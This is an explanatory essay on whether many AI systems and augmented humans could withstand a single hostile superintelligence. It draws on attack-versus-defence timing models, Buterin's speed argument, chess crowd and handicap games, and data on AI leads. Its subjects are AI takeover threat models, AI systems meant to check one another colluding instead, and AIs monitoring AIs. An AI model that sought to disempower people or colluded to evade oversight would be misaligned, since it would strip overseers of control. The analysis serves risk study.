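# Can many AI systems and augmented humans defend against a single superintelligence?

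## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence usually means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. Writers on AI safety have argued for years about what people could do if one turned against them. Some argue that people would not face it alone, because other AI systems would be around and people might by then have found ways to extend their own thinking with computers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, discussed both possibilities in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023).

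Suppose a company trains an AI system that is far more capable than any other, and the system starts to pursue goals that leave no room for people. Other companies and governments still run their own, weaker AI systems. Together they own most of the world's computer chips, power stations and weapons, and they have billions of people on their side, at least at first. The question is whether these advantages are enough to defeat an attacker that thinks better than they do.

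The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have tried to pin down what the answer depends on, and they reduce the contest to three lengths of time. The leading system needs an attack time, *A*, to prepare a strike that would permanently disempower anyone without a defence. A second system begins its development some time later; call that lag *L*. Once it has grown up it needs a defence time, *D*. The leader ends up alone if

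*A* < *L* + *D*

The defender therefore has to prepare faster than the attacker, by enough to make up for its late start. The time the two systems take to reach full strength cancels out, assuming it is the same for both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then assign rough probability distributions to the lag, the attack time and the defence time. With an average lag of 60 units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is close to certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

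Both authors admit that nobody knows the real values. In the simple version of the model, chips, allies and billions of people count only so far as they shorten or lengthen one of the three times. An attack either settles everything or fails, so the model leaves out a long war that neither side wins. Still, the inequality shows why the defenders' greater resources do not answer the question by themselves, since resources that arrive after the attack cannot help.

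### Three ways to be superintelligent

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost everything, from dealing with others and judging wisely to doing original science. It could be made of anything, so an ensemble of networked computers would qualify. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they do things that no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many others, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

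In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, and the differences between them matter a great deal for planning a defence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example, from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, is a copy of a brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, which would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. One mind's speed advantage over another is how many times faster it completes the same thinking. An attacker with a speed advantage of 1,000 can do in one day the thinking that would take the defenders nearly three years. It does not get three years of laboratory experiments or factory output in that day, because faster thinking does not speed up physical processes.

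A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of anything existing today. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described something like this when he pictured future AI as "an automated organization" doing science, engineering and manufacturing (quoted in Willison, 2023). A collective can grow by adding members or improve by organising them better.

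The remaining kind, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a person and can think thoughts that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Having more gorillas would not change that, and having faster-thinking gorillas probably would not either.

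Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists three weaknesses of collectives like the defenders in the case above. A collective must be able to split its task into parts that its members can do at the same time, it loses effort to communication among them, and it cannot produce any single piece of work as quickly as one fast mind can. Her example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. She inferred that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything. That inference is limited to comparable collectives, and the defenders here would have far more hardware than the attacker.

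In the comments under Grace's guide, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so that hiring more scientists now achieves almost nothing. He had not put his data online. Another reader, who had worked on experiments with the material graphene, replied that the easy discoveries were gone and that each new experiment was harder than the last. Neither comment settles how much extra minds add, but both give reason to doubt that a billion allies would be a billion times as strong as one.

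Digital minds of any kind would have further advantages over biological ones. Grace's summary of Bostrom gives components ten million times faster than neurons and signals that travel about two million times faster than the brain's. Thought would not speed up by the same factor, because a brain does much of its work in parallel. Owners could also copy a digital mind at will, and the copies could share its goals. A "single" superintelligence might therefore run as a hundred thousand copies, which would count as one actor because of those shared goals. The defenders can copy their systems too, and they own more chips to run them on.

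### Domination, balance and the tools of defence

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others together. Readers of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later part of the same guide, applied the idea to the Spanish conquests in America, where Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. One objection was that imported diseases and local rebels were responsible for much of the Spanish success. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI system would have helpers too, and might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge. If he is right, the defenders cannot assume that all the billions of humans will be on their side.

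Such an advantage always depends on the strength of the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have won the whole world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In the discussion under Grace's guide, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument about money. He wrote that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still command only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He concluded that one project could take over the world only through a rapid and unexpected jump in ability.

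A decisive strategic advantage might lead to a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, stressed that a singleton need not be a tyrant, or even a machine, and that a democratic world republic could be one. A balance of power among AIs is the opposite, a lasting state in which many AI systems have comparable power and none can dominate. This would be the case if, say, six companies each ran a system able to detect and block an attack by any of the other five. Buterin calls this aim "polytheistic AI".

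Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. For example, a model might find a better training method, its developer might use the method to train a successor, and the successor might find a better method still. People who expect one project to get far ahead of the rest usually expect it to happen this way. Grace added that as long as most of a project's improvement comes from the outside world, the outside world must be improving at a similar pace, so the project's lead stays small.

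The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. If a program has many hidden flaws, and attacker and defender can each afford to find only one, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this case to show why small budgets favour the attacker. A defender who can afford to find and repair nearly all the flaws is in a much better position, so the balance can shift toward the defender as spending grows.

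A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. One example is an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by intending to move a hand. The usual measure of a BCI is its information rate, the number of bits per second it reliably conveys. Mind uploading would go much further by running a working copy of a particular human brain on a computer.

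### Four questions

*Does one system pull ahead?* In the model above, this depends on the lag between the leader and the second-best system. If the lag is three weeks and an attack takes a year to prepare, the leader has gained little from being first. But if recursive self-improvement lets the leader do a decade of research in those three weeks, the others are much further behind in capability than a three-week lag would normally mean. Governments or rivals might also keep the lag short by forcibly stopping any project that gets too far ahead.

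*Do the other systems oppose it?* Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI system has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system takes control of everything, humanity has a ten per cent chance that the system shares its values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people can bargain and form coalitions. This argument depends on each system's chance being independent of the others. Developers who use similar data and methods may produce systems that fail in similar ways, in which case a hundred systems are closer to one independent chance than to a hundred. The systems may also collude, meaning that AI systems intended to check one another act together instead.

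*Does defence cost more than attack?* If a dollar of attack takes a hundred dollars to cancel, owning most of the world's hardware may not save the defenders. If attack costs more than defence, even fairly weak systems could hold out against a much cleverer one. With his d/acc programme, Buterin aims to make defence cheaper relative to attack by developing defensive, decentralised technology faster than other technology. The ratio of the two costs surely differs between fields, and an attacker can choose where to attack.

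*Can people keep a real part in the defence?* Human-computer cooperation, in which a person and a machine each supply part of the thinking, already ranges from editing tools to experimental implants. It may stop working once AI systems think much faster than people. In a 2007 talk, partly transcribed by a reader under Grace's guide, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said that people would probably be unable to monitor AI systems that think faster and more powerfully than they do, "but AIs could monitor AIs". Such a defence could succeed while people had no part in it and could only hope that the AIs protecting them stayed loyal, so the four questions can have different answers. Whether this would count as humanity defending itself is partly a question of values.

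### Where AI stands, and who believes what

In late 2026, several AI developers are nearly tied for the lead. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the leaders tied on a widely used index once he set aside the most expensive setting of Anthropic's model. AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without supervision, can now complete some long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR (May 2026) gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. None of this amounts to superintelligence. In the *International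 AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called AI abilities "jagged" because systems fail at some simple tasks while succeeding at hard ones, and Mowshowitz described recursive self-improvement as something the field is still approaching.

The main writers disagree on the larger question, and not always about the same thing. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth will eventually have a singleton, which could be good or bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he wants the free world to have it before its authoritarian rivals do. Omohundro hoped for a large population of AI systems and people under a common constitution, each with an interest in stopping anyone who breaks it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think that many systems would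 probably be safer for humanity than one, but their provisional estimates of the three times point towards one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter any bid for sole control by threatening to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Buterin considered a balance among many AI systems and leaned towards closer cooperation between people and machines, partly through brain-computer interfaces.

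## Buterin's argument that people with tools cannot match a much faster machine

Near the end of *My techno-optimism*, Buterin finds fault with two plans for superintelligence: a single world body that controls it, and a balance among many AI systems. He then argues, in two sentences, that people will have to work far more closely with computers. Set out as numbered premises, the argument is:

1. Unless a world government can detect and stop every small group working with a few GPUs (the chips that run most AI), someone will eventually build a superintelligence.
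2. It will think about a thousand times faster than people.
3. No combination of people "using tools with their hands" can hold its own against it.
4. Therefore cooperation between people and computers has to go much deeper than it does today.

The argument assumes that people and the machine will be opponents. Earlier in the essay, Buterin gives the usual reason to expect this, instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so almost any superintelligence has a reason to take resources from people and remove the threat they pose. He considers this a serious risk but not the likely outcome. In a 2024 interview with Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of something like extinction at 8 or 9 per cent.

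The claim that someone will eventually build a superintelligence rests on a political judgment. Buterin doubts that people would trust anyone with the power to prevent it, and he cites nine small online polls. In each, a majority would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let one company, government or international body monopolise it. He noticed that the same polls suggest a ban might be popular, and in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he favoured a treaty on the most advanced hardware to slow AI development. Such a treaty could delay a superintelligence for decades without making the claim false, because the claim is only that someone will build one eventually.

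But if small groups with ordinary chips can build a superintelligence, several of them probably will. Even if someone builds one, it doesn't follow that a single machine will face people who have nothing comparable, so the argument needs a further assumption.

### What a thousandfold speed advantage amounts to

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a human does about six weeks of human thinking in an hour, 2.7 years in a day and 19 years in a week. Because it doesn't sleep, it can do 24,000 hours of thinking in a day, which would take an employee working 2,000 hours a year 12 years.

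The thousand is a round number, and other writers use larger ones. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the ten-millionfold gap in speed between transistors and neurons. Even if imitating a single neuron firing took a thousand sequential steps, a digital brain would still be 10,000 times faster than a biological one. This calculation covers only what the hardware permits, not how to write the program, and moving data between chips would reduce the advantage. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems that think at 2,400 times human speed, which would fit six and a half years of human thinking into a day.

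Speed alone adds less thinking than one might expect from these numbers. One mind at 1,000 times human speed does as much thinking in a day as 3,000 employees on eight-hour shifts, and many companies employ more people than that. If the amount of thinking decided the contest, eight billion people would win easily. The fast mind has an advantage because it avoids the problems with dividing up work that Grace listed for collectives. It also reacts sooner. If the defenders meet twelve hours after discovering an attack, the attacker has had the equivalent of 16 months to prepare for whatever they decide.

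Physical work still takes as long as ever, though: bacteria need a night to grow, a chip factory takes years to build, a container ship needs about two weeks to cross the Pacific, and officials sign permits when they get round to it. If thinking makes up a fraction *p* of the time a project takes, and a machine does the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

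Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. If an attacker thinks 1,000 times faster, a project that is half thinking goes only about twice as fast, one that is 90 per cent thinking goes about ten times as fast, and even one that is 99 per cent thinking goes only about 91 times as fast. The attacker therefore gets close to the full thousandfold speedup only in work that is almost entirely thinking. Finding flaws in software is fairly close to that kind of work, unlike manufacturing weapons.

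Programming is also where machine speed is easiest to observe today. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a model from Anthropic to translate Bun, a popular toolkit he created for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, which would make the machine translation about 33 times faster.

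At their peak they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would produce a million lines in 13 hours, but most of the 11 days went on other things. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first complete draft took about two days, and none of it worked. The model then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors, and still had to get the program through its tests. Sumner watched the output for most of the period and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, copies of the model kept undoing one another's work. His disk was too small to give each its own copy of the code, so 64 of them shared four copies of the code and he forbade them to run slow commands.

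The factor of 33 therefore reflects the number of copies working in parallel as much as the speed of each one. The job also suited machines unusually well, because they could use the old code as a specification and test the new code with a suite of a million checks. The estimate of a year is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. There is some outside evidence that the translated code works. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any official release in his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is consistent with Sumner's statement that the tool already runs on the translated code.

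### Earlier arguments from speed and from numbers

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued from speed long before Buterin. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* says that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, because they can run through "what if" cases in their heads while natural selection must test every change on living animals. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations much faster to bring another shift of this kind. His comparison partly answers Amdahl's law, because a good enough simulation can replace some of the slow experiments.

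*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes this further. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one every second. People realise that the pattern is a message, and the whole planet sets to work on it. Readers sympathise with the humans, but the humans are in the position of the superintelligence, while the aliens, whose bits arrive slowly, are in ours. According to a LessWrong summary, the main lesson is that a large team going over the message bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. On this view, even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence.

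If Yudkowsky is right, slow experiments would hold a superintelligence back much less than they hold back people, because it would need far fewer of them. A story cannot establish this, since its author decides what the characters deduce. Commenting on Yudkowsky's argument on the blog Overcoming Bias, one reader objected that a few facts about the outside world would fit a very wide range of alien psychologies, so they would not reveal how to manipulate the aliens. He thought an AI able to contact the people of 2008 would defeat them if it chose to, but he was less sure about 2050, when people might encrypt their communications and monitor them for signs of such an AI.

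Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument that doesn't depend on AI being much faster or smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argued that AI systems with human-like skills would be a "civilization-level problem" if they set out to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people. Such numbers are conceivable because training a large model takes far more computing than running it once, so the chips used for training can then run many copies.

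Many copies of an AI system can do more thinking in total than a single fast mind. *AI 2027* combines speed and numbers, with 100 million copies running at 2,400 times human speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 240 billion people, thirty times the world's population. Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies working for the same side. It also depends on how the chips are divided, because an AI system that has not yet taken anything over can run only as many copies as its share of the hardware allows.

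### Crowds against a chess champion

Buterin offers no evidence for his claim that people with hand tools would lose, and nobody can test it directly. Chess at least has a long record of many weaker players facing one stronger player.

In June 1999, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, started a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to play. According to Microsoft's *Kasparov Makes First Move* (1999), the crowd had 24 hours to vote on each move, with advice from four young experts, and Kasparov then had 24 hours to reply. By Microsoft's count, more than 58,000 people voted over four months. The crowd lost when over half of the voters chose to resign at move 62, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess Team Quits Kasparov Internet Game*.

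The game was still close. The Independent's *Games*, a chess column written during the game, quoted Kasparov as saying that the middle part could have gone either way. By then he and two assistants, helped by several computers, had put in more than 100 hours of work, so the "one player" was really a small team with machines. On the crowd's side, Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* recounts that Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, proposed a completely new idea on move 10. From then until move 50, the voters followed her recommendation on every move, even when the other three advisers disagreed. Some people have called the game Kasparov versus Krush, a description she rejects. The crowd did well because it found a good analyst and followed her, and it is not obvious that another 58,000 voters would have added anything.

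In a more recent game, in 2024, former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew against more than 143,000, although the website that hosted the game had predicted he would win comfortably, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw* (2025). *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, quotes Carlsen's view that the crowd played very soundly but was not especially enterprising. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* mentions two older games, a draw in 2002, when Carlsen was 11, and his win against a Norwegian crowd in 2014. Overall, the crowds have two draws, three losses and no wins, but a draw would be enough for defenders who only need to survive.

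None of these champions had a speed advantage, since both sides got the same time for each move. The gap in skill between a world champion and a strong adviser like Krush is also modest, and much smaller than a superintelligence's lead would be.

### Chess with a piece missing

The gap in skill between people and today's chess programs is much larger. The free chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays games on the website Lichess in which it starts without one of its pieces, an old handicap called giving odds. These games show how much extra material a person needs to make up for being the weaker player.

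The Leela project published results in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds games, reported other results in two forum threads, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. "3 min + 2 s" means each player has three minutes for the whole game and gains two seconds with every move.

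| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | 10 min + 5 s at first, then adjustable | 1.5 of 4 | Leela Chess Zero, Kaufman |
| a knight | Awonder Liang | 3 min + 2 s | 8 of 10 | Leela Chess Zero |
| a knight | an anonymous grandmaster | 20 min + 5 s | 5.5 of 10 | Kaufman |
| a knight | Fabiano Caruana, a leading grandmaster | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5 of 9 | Kaufman |
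| a rook | grandmasters from the world's top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 | Leela Chess Zero |
| a rook | players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 | Leela Chess Zero |
| the queen (opponent without a knight) | international masters and a grandmaster | about 3 min | over 86% in 300 games | Leela Chess Zero |

An extra rook normally decides a game between two grandmasters. Some of the best players in the world had one against Leela in fast games and still scored only a quarter of the points. Leela used little time, averaging one to two seconds a move in the queen games.

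The human players did much better when they had more time to think. Liang lost none of his four games at time limits of ten minutes or more, but lost six of his ten three-minute games. That is a small sample, but the rook games show the same pattern. The Leela Chess Zero project found that Leela performed roughly 600 rating points better in three-minute games than in 90-minute games. A player with a lead that large would score about 97 per cent. The usual estimate for such a change of pace is about 500 points. Extra time helps the weaker side more, as an earlier report on the games, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, also concluded. In about 180 games at one minute each, against players with an average rating of 2560, Leela won 178 and drew two.

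Time limits matter to Buterin's argument because it assumes a much faster machine. A 90-minute chess game of 60 moves gives each player about two hours. A player who thinks a thousand times faster could do two hours' worth of thinking while only seven seconds passed for a human opponent. No human could do anything useful with an extra rook in seven seconds.

### Where chess misleads

The handicaps in these games are small compared with the advantage that defenders might have over a superintelligence early on, when they might have thousands of times its resources. Players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so a full army is worth 39. Leela's opponent has 8 per cent more material than Leela at knight odds, 15 per cent more at rook odds and 20 per cent more in the games without a queen. Chess suggests that a large enough advantage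 is decisive. A king on its own loses to a king, a queen and a rook, and any club player can manage the win against an engine of any strength. People disagree about whether a superintelligence could be in a similarly hopeless position, such as being confined to one data centre whose owners are willing to cut the power.

Chess is also almost entirely thinking. Neither player has to run experiments or wait for deliveries, so skill matters more in chess than it would in a war. Leela's games therefore probably exaggerate what an attacker could do with superior thinking alone.

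In other ways, chess makes the defenders look safer than they would be. The players take turns, so a faster player cannot make a thousand moves in a row. Both can see the whole board and know all the rules. Leela cannot hide a piece, invent a new one or take over one of its opponent's, but an attacker in the real world might do something like all of these. Chess also tests a narrow range of abilities, and a defender who holds out in one kind of contest may be helpless in another. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly describes a mind as a bundle of many kinds of thinking, and points out that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns.

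People can also practise against Leela as often as they like, whereas a world that lost its first contest with a superintelligence would not get a second. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how a player who had already won with the black pieces played Leela again with its other knight missing, and won using an opening line some 250 years old.

The people who played Leela had no engine of their own. A grandmaster with an extra knight and an equally strong engine to consult would almost certainly win, without having become a better player. Buterin's premise omits this kind of defender, because it gives people only tools. In 2025 he made much the same complaint about *AI 2027*, where the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. He wanted each person facing a superhumanly persuasive machine to have help from an AI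 only slightly less capable. It no longer follows that people with such help must join their brains to computers, though they would be relying on a machine whose advice they could not fully check.

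## Many AI systems in a balance of power

People who hope for a balance of power rely on defenders having their own AI systems. They want so many companies, countries and individuals to run systems of similar strength that no system can overpower the rest. Some systems may turn out to be dangerous, but they think humanity can survive that as long as the dangerous ones remain a minority and never get far ahead.

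OpenAI began with roughly this plan. Its founding statement, OpenAI (2015), described AI as an extension of individual human wills that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI, then a non-profit, promised to encourage its researchers to publish their work and to share any patents with the world. Explaining in an interview why this would be safe, its co-chair, Sam Altman, said that humanity can contain a Dr. Evil because most people are good and can act together. Similarly, *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit to stop AI from ruining the world* (2015) quotes him as expecting that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought this far more likely than one AI a billion times stronger than everything else.

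The comparison with people has a weakness, because AI systems may differ in intelligence much more than people do. No human is a thousand times cleverer than everyone else, so a human villain needs many helpers. Altman also assumed that most of the AI systems would be on humanity's side.

A balance of power among many AI systems had become the main alternative to a single world body in charge of AI by 2023, when Buterin discussed the idea under the name "polytheistic AI". The idea has probably gained supporters since then because several companies have caught up with OpenAI. But close competition now is weak evidence against a single eventual winner, because people who expect one also expect many projects to compete for first place.

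### Buterin's doubts

Buterin found polytheistic AI interesting but doubted that the balance would last, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. Computers on the Ethereum network run programs called clients, which are written by several independent teams. The community wants no client to control more than half of the network, since a bug in a majority client could disrupt the whole network. The share of one client, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to below 45 per cent by late 2023, and Buterin attributed this to deliberate, coordinated effort, not to the market. He added that many ordinary markets turn into monopolies if nobody intervenes.

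The Ethereum case is encouraging in one respect, because people noticed the imbalance and corrected it. But Prysm did nothing to stop its users from leaving. Buterin worries that recursive self-improvement could let the strongest AI pull ahead very quickly, and that once AI systems are more powerful than people, nothing will be able to restore the balance.

Buterin later proposed a remedy for concentrated power in general. According to *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, a news report on his essay *Balance of Power*, he argued that economies of scale now outweigh the forces that used to counteract them, and that governments should mandate the diffusion of technology. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes another part of the plan, which would let newcomers connect their products to a dominant company's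 without its consent. Both measures would reduce the leader's advantage, provided that somebody can still enforce them against the leader.

Buterin also objected that even if the balance among many superintelligent systems holds, people could still be pets. He compared an AI that takes orders from humans to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and guessed that the adult could talk the child into signing a release.

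### When a small lead becomes a large one

Whether a leader pulls away depends on how its growth rate changes as it becomes more capable. Let *x* be a project's capability. If every project grows by the same percentage each month, then

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*

and the ratio between any two projects never changes. A project that starts 10 per cent ahead is still 10 per cent ahead after ten years.

With recursive self-improvement, the percentage itself could rise as a project became more capable. A simple equation with this property is

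d*x*/d*t* = *rx*²

Its solution is *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *rx*₀*t*), where *x*₀ is the starting capability. With *r* = 1 and starting values of 1.1 and 1.0, the two projects develop like this:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The ratio hardly seems to change for most of the period, and then it rises sharply. In the equation, the leader's capability becomes infinite shortly after time 0.9. That is impossible, and a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would slow the growth before then. The equation can only describe part of the race, but the race might be decided during that part.

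The follower's delay stays the same throughout. It reaches a capability of 9.2 about 0.09 units of time after the leader does, and it reaches 110 after the same delay. A lead that looks constant in months can therefore hide a rapidly growing lead in capability. If capability doubles once every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

With a lag of four months, the factor is 2 when capability doubles every four months and 16 when it doubles every month. If capability doubled every week, the factor would exceed 100,000.

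Bostrom made a similar point with an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote. One project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and its rival is six months behind. Progress is slow for the first nine months, up to a "crossover point" after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and fast for the last three. The leader then becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover point.

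A sudden discovery could also create a large lead, even if growth is otherwise steady. Suppose everyone's capability doubles every four months, and one project finds a training method that makes its systems 1,000 times more capable overnight. Without the method, its rivals would need ten doublings, or more than three years, to reach that level. If they learn the method after three weeks, the lead lasts only three weeks. It is hard to predict which is more likely, because some ideas are easy to guess once people know they work.

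### How large the leads have been

The best record of which AI model leads comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. These figures appear to count models, not companies, so the total would include times when a company replaced its own leading model.

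Open-weight models are the most important group for a balance of power, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put them three months behind the best models on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a gap of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period came from the United States.

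The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI*, got a similar result in June 2026 with a different index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model on that date scored 60. The 3.4 months are only the age of the matched model, so they can't be used to predict how long open models will need to reach 60.

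Averages also hide differences between abilities. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Private tests, which developers cannot train their models to pass, have suggested that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open models badly.

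These lags are short by the standards of most industries. Together with the near-tie between developers in late 2026, they are decent evidence that no developer has a large lead yet, but weaker evidence about the future. An index point isn't a fixed amount of power, so an 8-point gap could mean that a model is 10 per cent more dangerous or ten times as dangerous. The index also scores a single model and doesn't account for how many copies its owner can run.

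Rankings also leave out models that only their developers can use. A company may work with its best model for months before it sells access. If the leader holds its models back for three months while its rivals release theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months is actually seven, but if all of them hold back equally, the measured lag is about right. A company whose model sped up its own research would have good reason to keep the model private, so public rankings would probably become less reliable just as the race accelerated.

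### Why rivals might keep up

People who expect a balance have two main replies to the growth equations: knowledge leaks, and returns diminish.

AI research has leaked a lot so far. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and rivals can train a model on the answers of a better one. Even without leaks, progress gets cheaper to copy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. It cites estimates that AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. If both trends hold, the cost of a given result halves about every six and a half months, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget can match the leader's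 current model in about 22 months.

However, the leader can also use cheaper chips and better algorithms to train an even better system. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large investors to keep their advantage even as older abilities spread to everyone else. In their model, smaller competitors catch up when performance approaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer company gains very little by improving them. A contest between AI systems may not have such a ceiling. In trading or litigation, a small advantage over the other side can bring most of the reward.

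The leading company also has some control over how much leaks. If it fears its rivals, it can stop publishing and selling access to its best model, although it can't do much about what former employees already know.

The argument from diminishing returns is about the equation itself. Suppose that growth depends only on the square root of capability:

d*x*/d*t* = *r*√*x*

With *r* = 1, two projects that start at 4 and 1 reach 49 and 36 after ten units of time, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.4. Some evidence supports returns of this kind. In language model training, each equal reduction in prediction error has required several times as much computing as the one before. Rapidly growing budgets and staff have also helped the field keep up its pace.

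This evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems do it instead, the number of researchers can grow with capability, and progress could speed up even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. No one knows which equation will apply then.

Whether a leading project can pull away from its rivals also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Training a new leading model commonly takes three to six months, so a project with a four-month lead can complete about one extra round before its rivals reach the same stage. To pull away in that time, it would have to improve in much shorter rounds, perhaps by changing the software around the model without retraining the model.

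### Ten defenders, together or apart

Even a leader that pulls far ahead of each rival might be weaker than all of them combined. Suppose a hostile system controls 1 per cent of the world's AI hardware and the defenders control the other 99 per cent. Let each side's strength be its share of the hardware multiplied by its efficiency, the amount of useful work it gets from each chip. If the defenders pool their hardware, the hostile system needs 99 times their efficiency to match them. If there are ten equal defenders who don't cooperate, each has 9.9 per cent, and the hostile system needs only 9.9 times their efficiency to match any one of them.

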